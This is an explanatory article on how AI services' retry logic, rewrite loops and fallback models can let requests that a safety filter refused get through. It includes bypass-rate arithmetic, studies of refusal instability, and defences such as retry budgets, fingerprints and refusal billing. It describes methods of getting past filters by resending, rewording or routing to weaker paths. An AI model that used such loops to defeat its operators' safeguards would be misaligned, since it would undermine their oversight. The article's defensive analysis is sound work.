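# Rewrite Loops and Fallback Paths as Ways Around AI Safety Filters

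## What an AI service can do after it refuses a request

Companies that sell access to AI models use automatic checks so that requests for things like working malware get no useful answer. A *safety filter* is any such check that can stop a request or an answer on policy grounds. It may be a separate program or a tendency that developers have trained into the model. A *refusal* occurs when a safety filter prevents a request from being served.

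After a refusal, software around the model may send the request again, reword it or pass it to another model, and each of these steps can produce the output that the first check stopped. Engineers usually add these steps because filters stop harmless requests and servers fail, rather than to get around the filter, and the steps do help with both problems. But nobody can then judge how permissive a service is from its main filter alone, because that also depends on everything the service does after a refusal.

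### From request to answer

When a user types a question into an application, the application forwards it to an AI provider. An input classifier usually checks the question before the main model receives it. A *classifier* is a model that reads a request or an answer and scores whether it falls in a forbidden category. If the score crosses a threshold, the service stops there. Otherwise the question goes to the main model, which its developers have trained to refuse some requests, so it may write a refusal instead of an answer. An output classifier then checks whatever the model writes, and the user sees the text only if it passes. A *path* is one complete route from a request's arrival to an answer, including all the checks along the way.

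Commercial services follow variations of this plan. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each graded at four levels from safe to high. If the application asked for streaming (text that arrives piece by piece as the model writes it), the service sends pieces until a classifier flags one, so a refusal can arrive after the user has read part of the answer. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections for Gemini models against severe harms, which no customer can disable, and further filters that each customer configures. Two applications built on the same model can therefore handle the same request quite differently. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the configurable filters are off by default for Gemini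 2.5 Flash and later models.

### The forms a refusal takes

Programs reach an AI service over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and every reply carries a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s mean a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s mean a fault at the server. Refusals appear in more than one of these ranges.

Azure returns an HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter" when its input classifier blocks a prompt. If the output classifier blocks the answer, Azure returns a 200, the success code, usually with no text and with "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended. Google also marks a blocked answer inside the reply and removes its content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal arrives as a successful reply with a special marker, and warns developers that monitoring based on error rates won't detect refusals.

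A trained refusal can be harder to spot, because it may be just a polite sentence where the answer should be. A person recognises it at once, but a program that expected a table of prices may store the apology as data. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a separate field for refusal text, so that developers who require answers in a fixed format could detect refusals in software without guessing from the wording. The sample reply is an ordinary completion whose refusal field reads "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request."

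A service can also return no text at all. When a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs extra checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees nothing, which looks much like a slow or dead connection.

Software can treat a refusal as an outage even when its programmers weren't careless. Programmers commonly write one block of code to handle everything that can go wrong with a remote call. Microsoft's sample code for .NET catches a filtered prompt in a general exception handler, which would also catch a lost connection. The sample is harmless as it stands, but if a developer later adds "on any exception, try the backup model", every policy refusal that arrives as an error will also go to the backup model, although nobody decided that it should. Software can also treat a refusal as a success, with milder results. The user gets an apology or an empty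 page, and the operator's error charts show no increase.

### The possible next steps, and why builders add them

The simplest thing a service can do after a refusal is stop and tell the user. It can also keep trying to get an answer. A *retry* sends the refused or failed request again, unchanged. A *rewrite loop* rewords the refused request and resubmits it until it passes or reaches a limit. A *fallback* is an alternative model or code path that takes over when the first one refuses, fails or is overloaded. Fallbacks often run in a *gateway*, software that routes requests from an application to several model providers and handles errors.

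If a check crashes or times out before returning a verdict, the service can *fail closed*, which means stopping the request, or *fail open*, which means letting it through. Azure fails open, so requests still complete, unfiltered, when its filtering system is down.

The main reason to continue after a refusal is that safety filters sometimes stop harmless requests, known as *false positives*. Anthropic notes that benign security research, life-science work and machine-learning work can trigger its classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says its systems may occasionally flag legitimate activity, including activity unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

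In *Azure OpenAI API*, a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dw-eastwind (2026) describes building a quotation system for industrial safety and monitoring equipment and getting a content-filter error from a routine product search. One post doesn't show how common the problem is, but a firm in that position loses a sale with no gain in safety and has an obvious motive to retry another way. Microsoft's advice in its documentation for a blocked prompt is also to "Modify the prompt and try again." Following this advice by hand is a way to clarify a request, and automating it creates a rewrite loop.

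The other motive is reliability. Model providers have outages and limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, and the standard remedy is to wait and resend, or to keep a second provider ready. These failures are unrelated to policy, but the same code often handles refusals too, either through the confusion described above or because the developer wanted one mechanism for every kind of failure.

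Providers can also train models to make fewer needless refusals, which gives people less reason to build ways around them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions as an alternative to flat refusals, and reports that this did better than refusal training on both safety and helpfulness.

### A system is as permissive as its paths combined

Suppose a service has $n$ paths, and let $A_i$ be the set of requests that path $i$ serves. A system that tries the paths one after another until one of them gives an answer will serve

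$$A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n,$$

the union of those sets. Put the other way round, it refuses only what every path refuses. The order of the paths affects which model answers and at what cost, but it makes no difference to what gets served.

Checks along a single path combine in the opposite way. A request must pass all of them, so adding a check can only shrink $A_i$, while adding a path can only enlarge the union. A backup path protects uptime, so it is easy to overlook that it also gives a disallowed request another place to succeed.

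The other next steps fit the same formula. A rewrite loop is a path whose first stage rewords the request, so $A_i$ is the set of original requests that get through in some reworded form. If a check fails open, the route without that check counts as a separate path.

This example uses three paths and five requests. Path 1 is the main model, with classifiers on its input and output. Path 2 is an older model with different training, and path 3 is a backup provider with no output classifier. The first three requests are harmless and the last two are disallowed.

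| Request | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | All in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a recipe to metric units | serves | serves | serves | serves |
| Price a set of gas detectors | serves | refuses | serves | serves |
| Summarise a paper on vaccines | refuses | serves | refuses | serves |
| Disallowed request X | refuses | serves | refuses | serves |
| Disallowed request Y | refuses | refuses | serves | serves |

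The combined system serves all three harmless requests, as the builder wanted, including the vaccine paper that path 1 alone turned away. It also serves both disallowed requests. The *bypass rate* is the share of disallowed test requests for which the whole system, after all retries and fallbacks, returns disallowed output. Path 1 alone would have a bypass rate of 0%, and each of the other two paths would have a rate of 50%. The combined system's rate is 100%. In general, the combined rate is at least that of the path with the highest rate, and it can be as high as the sum of all the paths' rates, up to 100%.

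How close the combined rate comes to that sum depends on how much the paths overlap in what they answer. Three paths behind the same input classifier will mostly refuse the same requests, so together they will answer few more than the most permissive path does alone. Paths from three companies with different policies may overlap very little. The table also shows that not every path is needed. Without path 3, the system would still serve every harmless request, and the bypass rate would fall to 50%. If the service required all three paths to accept a request, it would only convert recipes.

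In this simplified example, each path always refuses or always answers a given request, but a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The example also doesn't distinguish useful answers from useless ones, and a weak model may comply with a disallowed request but produce nothing useful.

The union covers every path that a request can reach, including those it reaches only under unusual conditions. If path 3 runs only when the other two are overloaded, for example, a test under light load would measure a bypass rate of 50%, even though the rate under heavy load would be 100%.

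### Older security principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to data, and two of them are directly relevant to retries and fallbacks.

*Fail-safe defaults* means basing access "on permission rather than exclusion", so the system denies access unless listed conditions are met. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured this approach because it makes design mistakes easier to find. When a rule that grants permission is faulty, it tends to refuse someone, who complains, and the fault is found quickly. A faulty rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Most AI safety filters work by exclusion, blocking a list of forbidden categories and passing everything else. A general-purpose assistant can hardly do otherwise, since nobody can list all the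 acceptable questions in advance. Its designers can still choose what happens when the filter returns no verdict, and the principle favours treating a missing verdict as a refusal (failing closed).

*Complete mediation* is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it covers retries and fallbacks, which are recovery code. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result may no longer hold. A service relies on a remembered result when it checks a request once and then lets any backup model answer it without another check. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs a closer look but may be fine.

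Web browsers provided a clear example in 2014 of what can happen when recovery code escapes these rules. Browsers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, the successor to the older SSL. Normally the browser offers the newest version it knows, and the server answers with the newest version both support. Some faulty servers broke off the connection instead. To keep those sites working, browsers retried with an older version, then an older one still. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) called this the "downgrade dance" in *This POODLE Bites*.

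The browser could not tell whether a connection had failed because of an old server, a network glitch, or an attacker deliberately breaking it. An attacker on the network could therefore block each attempt to use a newer version until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which was nearly fifteen years out of date, even when browser and server both supported something much better. A flaw in SSL 3.0 then let the attacker recover the cookies that keep a user logged in, using about 256 requests per byte. This is a *downgrade attack*, in which the attacker causes failures until the system chooses the weak option, without having to defeat the strong one. In terms of the formula, a path meant for rare breakdowns is reachable whenever somebody can cause one.

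In the blog post *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (ImperialViolet, 2014), the Google engineer Adam Langley called this kind of fallback "a landmine for the future". He removed the fallback to SSL 3.0 from the development version of Chrome, knowing that some sites would break. He and Möller had also designed a more general fix, which became an internet standard the following year as *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015). Under the standard, a browser that retries with an older protocol version adds a marker meaning "this is a fallback". A server that receives the marker and supports a newer version than the one offered rejects the connection with an "inappropriate_fallback" alert. A browser designed to tolerate network glitches should then retry with the highest version it supports.

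The signal worked only if both sides had adopted it, and Moeller and Langley insisted that it was no substitute for negotiating versions properly. They also allowed browsers to leave it out while a new version was still being rolled out, when a connection using a slightly older version might be better than none. RFC 8996, a later standard, made their document obsolete.

When an AI service retries a request that an earlier path refused on policy grounds, it could copy the idea by attaching a note of the refusal, so that the next path applies a check at least as strict. In the browser case, the user and the server both wanted the strong connection, and a third party was interfering. With AI services, though, the person who sends a disallowed request wants the weaker path and has reason to drop the note, so the service must attach it. A provider can't do that when the fallback runs in a customer's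 own code.

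## Sending the same request again

The same path can give different results for the same request, so resending a refused request unchanged sometimes gets an answer.

### Why the verdict can change

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of random picks. Suppose a model gives a 97% probability to openings that lead to a refusal and 3% to openings that lead to an answer. A person who sends the request once will almost certainly get a refusal, but will probably get at least one answer after sending it thirty times.

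The same request can produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded requests, found that only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical between runs, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts flipped.

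Those flips nearly cancelled out. The average was also stable in *SafeStart* (2026), where rerunning seven models with the requests in shuffled order changed the overall rate of harmful answers by at most 2.75 percentage points. A stable average is good enough for comparing two models, but someone who resends a refused request needs it to be answered only once.

Separate classifiers also add some variation. If a request scores almost exactly at the threshold, a rounding difference can put it on either side. An output classifier's score can vary more because it reads a newly written answer each time.

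The second attempt may also reach different software, because providers spread traffic over many servers and update them in stages. Anthropic writes in its help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that it is still tuning its classifiers to reduce false positives and is factoring in trust signals from accounts. The same words could therefore get a different result next month or when sent from a different account.

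### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested, the 20 responses did not all get the same label. When only the seed varied, labels differed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

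Some of these flips matter little because they are between a flat refusal and a hedged partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model also gave different labels to identical text, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0 for one of the four models. A higher flip rate did not mean more harmful answers. Full answers were rarest at temperature 1, possibly because the text was less coherent.

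The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Of the requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Larsen attributes the difference to training that gives models clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the boundary for copyright vague. This seems plausible, though the study didn't test it. The models were small and ran without separate classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial service.

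If a request gets past a filter once in a thousand tries, testing it twenty times will usually miss this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests from five open models. With a single greedy answer, 0.3% to 16.6% of the requests produced something harmful, depending on the model. Over 10,000 answers, 17.9% to 99.5% did so at least once.

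### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let $p$ be the chance that one try at a given request passes. The chance of a refusal is then $1-p$. If the tries are independent, meaning that the random draw in one has no bearing on the next, the chance of $k$ refusals in a row is $(1-p)^k$. At least one try passes in every other case, so

$$P(\text{at least one pass in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one pass is 9.6% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. While $kp$ is small, this chance is close to $kp$, so each of the first few retries adds about as much risk as the original request.

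The formula applies to one request with a known $p$. It can be badly wrong if $p is replaced with an average pass rate over many requests. Suppose a tester finds that 1% of disallowed requests pass on the first try. Here are three services that would all produce this figure, with the chance that a randomly chosen request gets through after more tries.

| How the 1% comes about | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
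|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has $p$ = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One request in a hundred always passes, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| $p$ varies as Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a probability that differs from case to case. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of $0.1/(0.1+9.9)$, or 1%, with most requests very close to zero and a few far above the mean. To get the last row, average $(1-p)^k$ over that distribution and subtract the result from 1:

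$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{9.9+j}{10+j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next try fails after $j$ refusals. The chance that it passes is therefore $0.1/(10+j)$, which starts at 1%, drops to 0.5% after ten refusals and reaches 0.1% after ninety. The chance falls because each refusal is further evidence that the request is one of the hard ones. If every request had $p$ = 1%, a refusal would give no new information and the chance would stay at 1%. If requests either always passed or never did, the chance would fall to zero after one refusal.

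*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives formulas for the chance of at least one success when a single request is repeated and when many different requests are sent once each. Under the same Beta distribution, a hundred tries at one request have a 22% chance of at least one success, while a hundred different requests, tried once each, have a 63% chance. A provider should therefore expect some disallowed answers across all its traffic, even if most people who keep resending a single request fail.

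Published repeated-sampling data mostly resemble the Beta case, with a long tail of requests that almost never pass. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for all but one of the models they examined in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

The spread of $p$ can also change while its average stays the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the single-try success rate barely changed across most sampling settings, while the share of requests with at least one success rose as fewer requests had a $p$ near zero. A test that sends each request only once would have missed this change.

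It is just as risky to infer $p$, the chance of success per try, from the share of requests that succeed at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that when 50 plain requests were sent 100 times each, about 42% succeeded at least once, as judged by hand. This result would fit a $p$ of roughly 0.5% for every request, but it would fit equally well if 42% of the requests succeeded every time and the rest never did. The paper cautions that its figure doesn't estimate the chance per try. An automatic check that looked only for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, because it counted any answer without such a phrase as a success, including incoherent ones.

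### Retry settings that include refusals

Some software makes these extra tries automatically. LiteLLM is a gateway that translates errors from many model providers into one common set, and its *Exception Mapping* lists policy refusals as a separate class with status code 400. Keeping them separate is good practice because it lets developers treat a refusal differently from a crash, but it also lets them retry refusals on purpose.

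LiteLLM's *Router* describes a setting called RetryPolicy, which sets the number of retries for each type of error. One example allows no retries for a wrong password, two for a timeout, three for exceeding a rate limit and three for a policy violation. Another allows four for a policy violation. A related setting controls when the gateway temporarily stops using a deployment (one copy of a model at one provider) that keeps failing. In the examples, the limit is 100 a minute for rate-limit errors but 1,000 for policy violations. The higher limit makes sense for finding broken servers, because a server that refuses a request is working properly, but it also means that a stream of refused requests will rarely trigger the cutoff.

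These numbers are examples for developers to adapt. Three retries do little for a request that a filter almost always blocks. At $p$ = 1%, the first try and three retries together have a 3.9% chance of a pass. Retries help far more with borderline requests. If a filter blocks a request half the time, four tries have a 94% chance of a pass.

Builders often want that effect. GitLab's *Automatically retry content-blocked Vertex AI requests*, a proposed code change from around version 16.3 of the company's software-development platform, was meant to add automatic retries to a feature that explains security flaws in code. Google's moderation occasionally blocked the explanations because the subject was so close to hacking. The developer who proposed it argued that retrying would deliver an answer more consistently because language models are non-deterministic. The change reused code for exponential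 backoff, which waits longer after each failure and is meant to relieve overloaded servers. If every try failed, the software would report a rate-limit error, so the logs would show a policy refusal as heavy traffic.

Anthropic advises developers against resending a refused request to the same model because doing so "usually earns another refusal." It recommends trying a different model instead. This advice makes sense because a refusal is evidence of a low $p$, and because these refusals come from classifiers, which normally give the same text nearly the same score each time. Larsen's flips came from models that sampled their own refusals, where chance can play a larger role. However, Anthropic gives no figure for "usually", and even a small chance of success on each attempt would offer little protection against someone prepared to send a request thousands of times.

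### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a retry budget, a fixed number of tries that a request may use before the refusal becomes final. Every layer of software has to share the same budget, because separate limits multiply. If an application makes up to three attempts and the gateway makes up to four tries per attempt, one click can produce twelve tries. At $p$ = 1%, the chance of a pass rises from 3.9% with four tries to 11.4% with twelve. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* tells developers to allow for both client and gateway retries when they set time limits. A request can also set its retry count to zero, which switches off the gateway's retry policy for that model group and lets the application alone control retries.

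A retry budget can allow several tries after a timeout and none after a policy refusal. Some harmless requests will then fail even though one more attempt would have succeeded. Anthropic recommends a budget for each request, not for each turn or session, because an agent (a model that carries out a task through many calls) and its subagents can run into several refusals in one turn. A shared budget could leave harmless later steps with no retries, but separate budgets allow a long task to make many tries in total. A user who types the same question again also starts a new request with a full budget.

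A service can counter repeated requests by storing a fingerprint of each request it refuses and returning the same refusal whenever the fingerprint reappears. A hundred tries then have the same chance of a pass as one, $p$. Anthropic does something similar for customers who use its server-side fallback. After a conversation falls back to another model, for about an hour the service keeps a fingerprint of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, and sends later requests in the conversation straight to that model. Anthropic says the purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that would predictably fail again, and warns that the mechanism is best-effort, so the original model may still receive the request.

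Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about remembered results applies less strongly to remembered refusals, because an out-of-date refusal inconveniences a user, whereas an out-of-date permission lets a disallowed request through. Still, if a harmless request is refused by chance, resending it won't help until the stored refusal expires. A fingerprint of the exact text also stops matching as soon as the user changes a word.

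Counting refusals across a whole account catches people who vary the wording or open new sessions. The provider can slow down or review an account that collects too many. Anthropic counts refused requests against a customer's rate limits, which caps the number of tries per minute. Counting over a longer period requires keeping records of what customers do. According to an older version of xAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company stored request data for 30 days to detect abuse. Account counts can also lead to restrictions on the wrong people. Security researchers collect refusals in their ordinary work, and a business may serve thousands of users through one account, so a single persistent user could get all of them restricted. A determined user can also open another account.

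Charging for refusals makes every failed try cost money. If each try costs $c$ and has the same chance $p$ of passing the filter, the average cost of getting one request through is $c/p$, or a hundred times the price of one request when $p$ is 1%. As of September 2026, Anthropic bills for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories: biology, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, so people with harmless requests should seldom be charged for a refusal.

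Anthropic doesn't charge for refusals in cybersecurity, or in a general category covering other harms, if they arrive before any output. Once an answer has begun, it bills for the input and any output so far, in every category. The price of one short request is unlikely to stop a curious individual, so the policy mainly affects people who send requests in bulk. Repeated early refusals are still free in cybersecurity, where false positives are a bigger problem, so the rate limit has to restrain repeated requests there. Anthropic says the list of categories may change as it continues to measure and refine its false positive rates.

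## Rewriting a refused request until it passes

Changing a few words in a refused request gives the filter a new text to check, and the new text may pass. People often do this by hand. Software can do it too, usually by prompting a language model for another wording, and can repeat this for as long as its programmer allows.

### Where services reword requests

Image generators made rewording an ordinary product feature. In DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, a language model expanded the user's text, even a single word, into a longer description for the image model. According to *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), this step put the text into a form that suited the image model and was supposed to make it comply with OpenAI's policies, for example by keeping out copyrighted characters. In 2024, Microsoft also listed "prompt transformation"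 among the default safety settings of Azure OpenAI, next to classifiers and blocklists.

This kind of rewrite can run once per request, whether or not a filter has refused anything. It becomes a loop when a refusal triggers it. Some developers would build such a loop deliberately, to help customers like the seller of safety equipment whose product search set off a content filter. Their software uses a language model to rephrase the blocked text and sends the result, and the customer never sees the refusal.

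Other developers can create a loop by accident when they use a validator, a program that checks a model's output against fixed rules, such as "reply with a table that has three columns". When the output breaks a rule, the validator can return it to the model with a description of the fault and a request for a corrected version. This works well for a missing column, but a trained refusal also breaks the rule because it is not a table. The validator then sends the model a message that its answer was invalid, with an instruction to produce the table.

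Microsoft's advice to modify a blocked prompt and try again can have the same effect, because it also appears in the error message that the software receives. An agent that corrects its own failed calls may follow that advice, which creates an unplanned rewrite loop in the system.

### The loop as a procedure

A typical loop has five steps:

1. Check the request. If it passes, send it to the main model and stop.
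2. If the filter refuses it, collect whatever reason comes with the refusal.
3. Give the request and the reason to a language model (the rewriter), and ask for a new version that deals with the reason but still asks for what the user wants.
4. Check the new version. If it passes, send it to the main model and stop.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new version, unless the loop has reached its limit. At the limit, show the user the refusal.

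For example, a school library might run an assistant that must not reveal how novels end, with a classifier that refuses any request that appears to ask for an ending. A pupil asks, "When does story hour end?" and the classifier refuses, presumably because of the words "story" and "end". The rewriter corrects this false positive by suggesting "What are the opening hours of the story corner?", which passes and gets the pupil a useful answer.

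Another pupil asks who the thief is in a detective novel, *The Boathouse Lamp*. The classifier rejects the question and gives the reason that it is a request for an ending. The rewriter tries "What happens in the last chapter?", which the classifier also rejects, because it mentions the last chapter. The next version, "Whom does the inspector arrest on page 312?", passes, and the answer names the thief. The library's policy failed even though the pupil asked one plain question, with no plan to get around anything, and the rewriter followed its instructions.

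### Why the loop finds the filter's errors

Let $q$ be the original request and $r$ a rewrite of it. The loop looks for an $r$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$F(r) = \text{pass} \quad\text{and}\quad s(q, r) \ge \tau.$$

Here $F$ is the filter's verdict, $s$ is a score for how well the rewrite preserves what the user asked for, and $\tau$ is the lowest score the developer accepts. A simple loop may have no calculated score, only an instruction telling the rewriter to "keep the user's meaning".

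A perfect filter would base its decision only on what the user would get, regardless of wording. If $q$ is disallowed, the filter would refuse every faithful rewrite of it too, and the loop would always run to its limit. So when a real loop succeeds with a disallowed request, either the filter made an error, or the rewrite changed the request's purpose and the score did not reflect the change. If the loop preserves meaning well, most of these successes come from filter errors.

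The software can't distinguish a rewrite that gets a harmful request past the filter from one that corrects a false positive, because its records show both as a refusal followed by a pass. A developer who compares several rewriters and keeps the one with the fewest final refusals will probably choose the one that is best at getting both kinds of request through.

However, the mix of harmless and disallowed requests changes from round to round. Suppose a filter has refused 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 disallowed. Each rewrite has a 60% chance of passing if the request is harmless and a 5% chance if it is disallowed. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the rounds are independent.

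| Rewrite | Harmless requests newly served | Disallowed requests newly served | Disallowed share of new passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 540 | 5.0 | 0.9% |
| 2nd | 216 | 4.8 | 2.2% |
| 3rd | 86 | 4.5 | 5.0% |
| 4th | 35 | 4.3 | 11% |
| 5th | 14 | 4.1 | 23% |
| 10th | 0.1 | 3.2 | 96% |

Most of the harmless requests pass in the first round or two, so few are left for later rounds. The disallowed ones keep getting through at nearly the same rate from round to round, so they make up a growing share of the requests that pass. With a limit of five rewrites, the service answers 891 of the harmless requests and about 23 of the disallowed ones. With a limit of two, it answers 756 and about 10. A builder can argue for either limit, but there is almost no reason to choose a limit of ten.

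As with plain retries, some real requests are harder to get through than others, and the harder ones would pass less often in late rounds than the table suggests. A rewriter that learns from each refusal could raise the pass rate in those rounds, since its later attempts may be better than its first.

### Removing the purpose instead of the wording

A service can instead have its rewriter remove the part of the request that the policy forbids and keep the rest. For the second pupil, the rewritten request might be "Describe the plot of *The Boathouse Lamp* up to the discovery of the theft." The pupil then learns what the book is about without learning the ending.

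A rewrite is a bypass if the answer to it gives the user what the policy was meant to withhold, however innocent the wording. That makes the question about page 312 a bypass, unlike the question about the plot.

The usual score, which measures how well a rewrite preserves the user's intent, favors the worse rewrite. The plot question scores low because it leaves out the one thing the pupil wanted, while the page 312 question scores high. A loop that picks the highest-scoring version to pass the filter will choose the page 312 question. To prevent this, the developer has to score only how well a rewrite preserves the permitted part of the request, so some component must first identify that part. If no part is permitted, the system should not rewrite the request.

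The service should also tell the user about the change. Otherwise the pupil may think that the assistant misunderstood the question, or that the plot summary is all that exists. An honest user whose request was wrongly flagged can then explain what they meant, which gives the next check more information than another automatic guess would.

### Which versions to check and compare

Some services check only the user's original text and then let the rewriter expand it. The rewriter may add something the user never asked for, and that addition goes unchecked. For example, a pupil types "Tell me about *The Boathouse Lamp*", the classifier passes it, and the rewriter turns it into a request for a full summary "including the solution of the mystery". Image generators that turn one word into a paragraph are especially exposed, because the rewriter produces nearly all the text that reaches the image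 model. The remedy is to check the exact text that the main model will receive, after the last program that can alter it has run, and to check the output as well.

Checking only the rewrite causes the opposite problem. The question about page 312 could come from a pupil who has finished the book and is writing an essay. The original question made the purpose plain, but the loop removed that evidence. A service should therefore give its classifier the original, the reason for the refusal and the rewrite together, and have it check whether the rewrite still requests what the policy withheld. Each check then takes more compute because the classifier has more to read. The classifier may also repeat a false positive, since seeing an earlier refusal may make it more likely to refuse again. It therefore needs examples in which the first verdict was wrong.

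A loop that compares each rewrite only with the previous one can also drift away from the original request. Software often measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and taking the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. If every rewrite must score at least 0.9 against the previous one, each step can change the angle by up to about 26 degrees, and these changes can add up. After three rewrites the angle to the original may be 78 degrees, a cosine of only 0.2, and after four it may exceed 90 degrees. The last version may then have nothing to do with the request, even though every rewrite met the threshold.

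That is the worst case, since it requires every step to go in the same direction. Smaller drift can still give a harmless user the answer to a different question, or turn a permitted request into a forbidden one through a series of small changes. The remedy is to compare every version with the original, and preferably to write every version from the original too, using the list of refusal reasons so far. But a faithful rewording of a disallowed request is also very close to its original, so the service still needs the check on the request's purpose.

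### A test of rewriting as a safeguard

Luxi He and colleagues tested how well rewriting a request removes forbidden content when it is meant to do so. They chose 50 well-known characters from films, animation and video games, such as Batman, Elsa and Mario, and asked image generators for each one by name. To imitate DALL-E's rewriting step, they had GPT-4 rewrite each request using DALL-E's instructions, which they had extracted. They then gave the rewritten requests to Playground v2.5, an openly available image model.

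A vision model, GPT-4V, judged whether each picture showed the character, and the score was the number of characters it recognised out of 50. Another program estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the picture still showed the general kind of thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse. The second measure is needed because a generator that drew random pictures would avoid every character without giving users what they wanted.

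The study also tested negative prompts, which list things the image model should avoid. The strongest list contained the character's name and ten words closely associated with the character. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Safeguard | Characters recognised (of 50) | Match with the user's general intent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt only | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting only | 14.3 | 0.80 |
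| Rewriting, with the name as negative prompt | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, with the strongest negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone removed about half of the characters, and the pictures fitted the user's general intent slightly better, probably because the longer text contained more detail. Adding the strongest negative prompt left about one in seven of the original detections. The same combination reduced detections on three other image models from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. It worked less well on a video model, where detections fell from 28 to 11.

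Rewrites can fail because they remove a character's name but keep recognizable details. The sample rewrite for Mario still includes his bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls. A filter that looks for names would pass this text, but an image model trained on many pictures of Mario can still draw him from it. He and colleagues counted how many of the five words most associated with each character remained in the rewrites. Failed rewrites contained 0.67 of them on average and successful ones 0.39. The difference is modest, so these words explain only part of the failures.

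A system that checks only the rewritten request loses the character's name, because the rewriter removes it. The system does much better if it keeps the name and puts it in the negative prompt, which lists what to avoid. Using information from the original request improved the result by about seven characters out of 50, while adding just the words "copyrighted character" to the negative prompt gave no improvement. A product would first have to recognise which character the user has in mind, and the main experiment assumed that it could.

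These results come from models that are now out of date. The automatic judge was 82.5% accurate, and the study simulated DALL-E's rewriting process and ran it with other image models. DALL-E 3 itself blocked requests that named a character, although some descriptions without a name still produced the characters. The study tested one rewrite per request. A loop that kept rewriting until a name filter passed the text would have stopped at the first version without a name, and the failures described here begin with such versions.

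### Rewording a request in order to judge it

A service can also use rewording as a defence, by having a model paraphrase each request and passing on the paraphrase instead of the original. This paraphrase defence can stop an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, but it does little against a request whose meaning is well disguised, since a good paraphrase preserves the disguise. It can also distort legitimate requests in which exact wording matters, such as a question about a line of code or a quotation.

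*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) uses "back-translation" to mean inferring a request from the model's answer. The main model first responds to the original request as usual. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal and the procedure ends. If it answers, a model reads the answer and infers what request could have led to it. The main model then receives this inferred request. If it refuses, the service refuses the original request too. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged.

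In the library, the answer to the page 312 question would be something like "The inspector arrests the gardener for the theft." A model that reads only this sentence might well infer the request "Who was the thief?", which the assistant would refuse. The user, who chose the wording of the original request, can only indirectly influence how the inferred one is worded.

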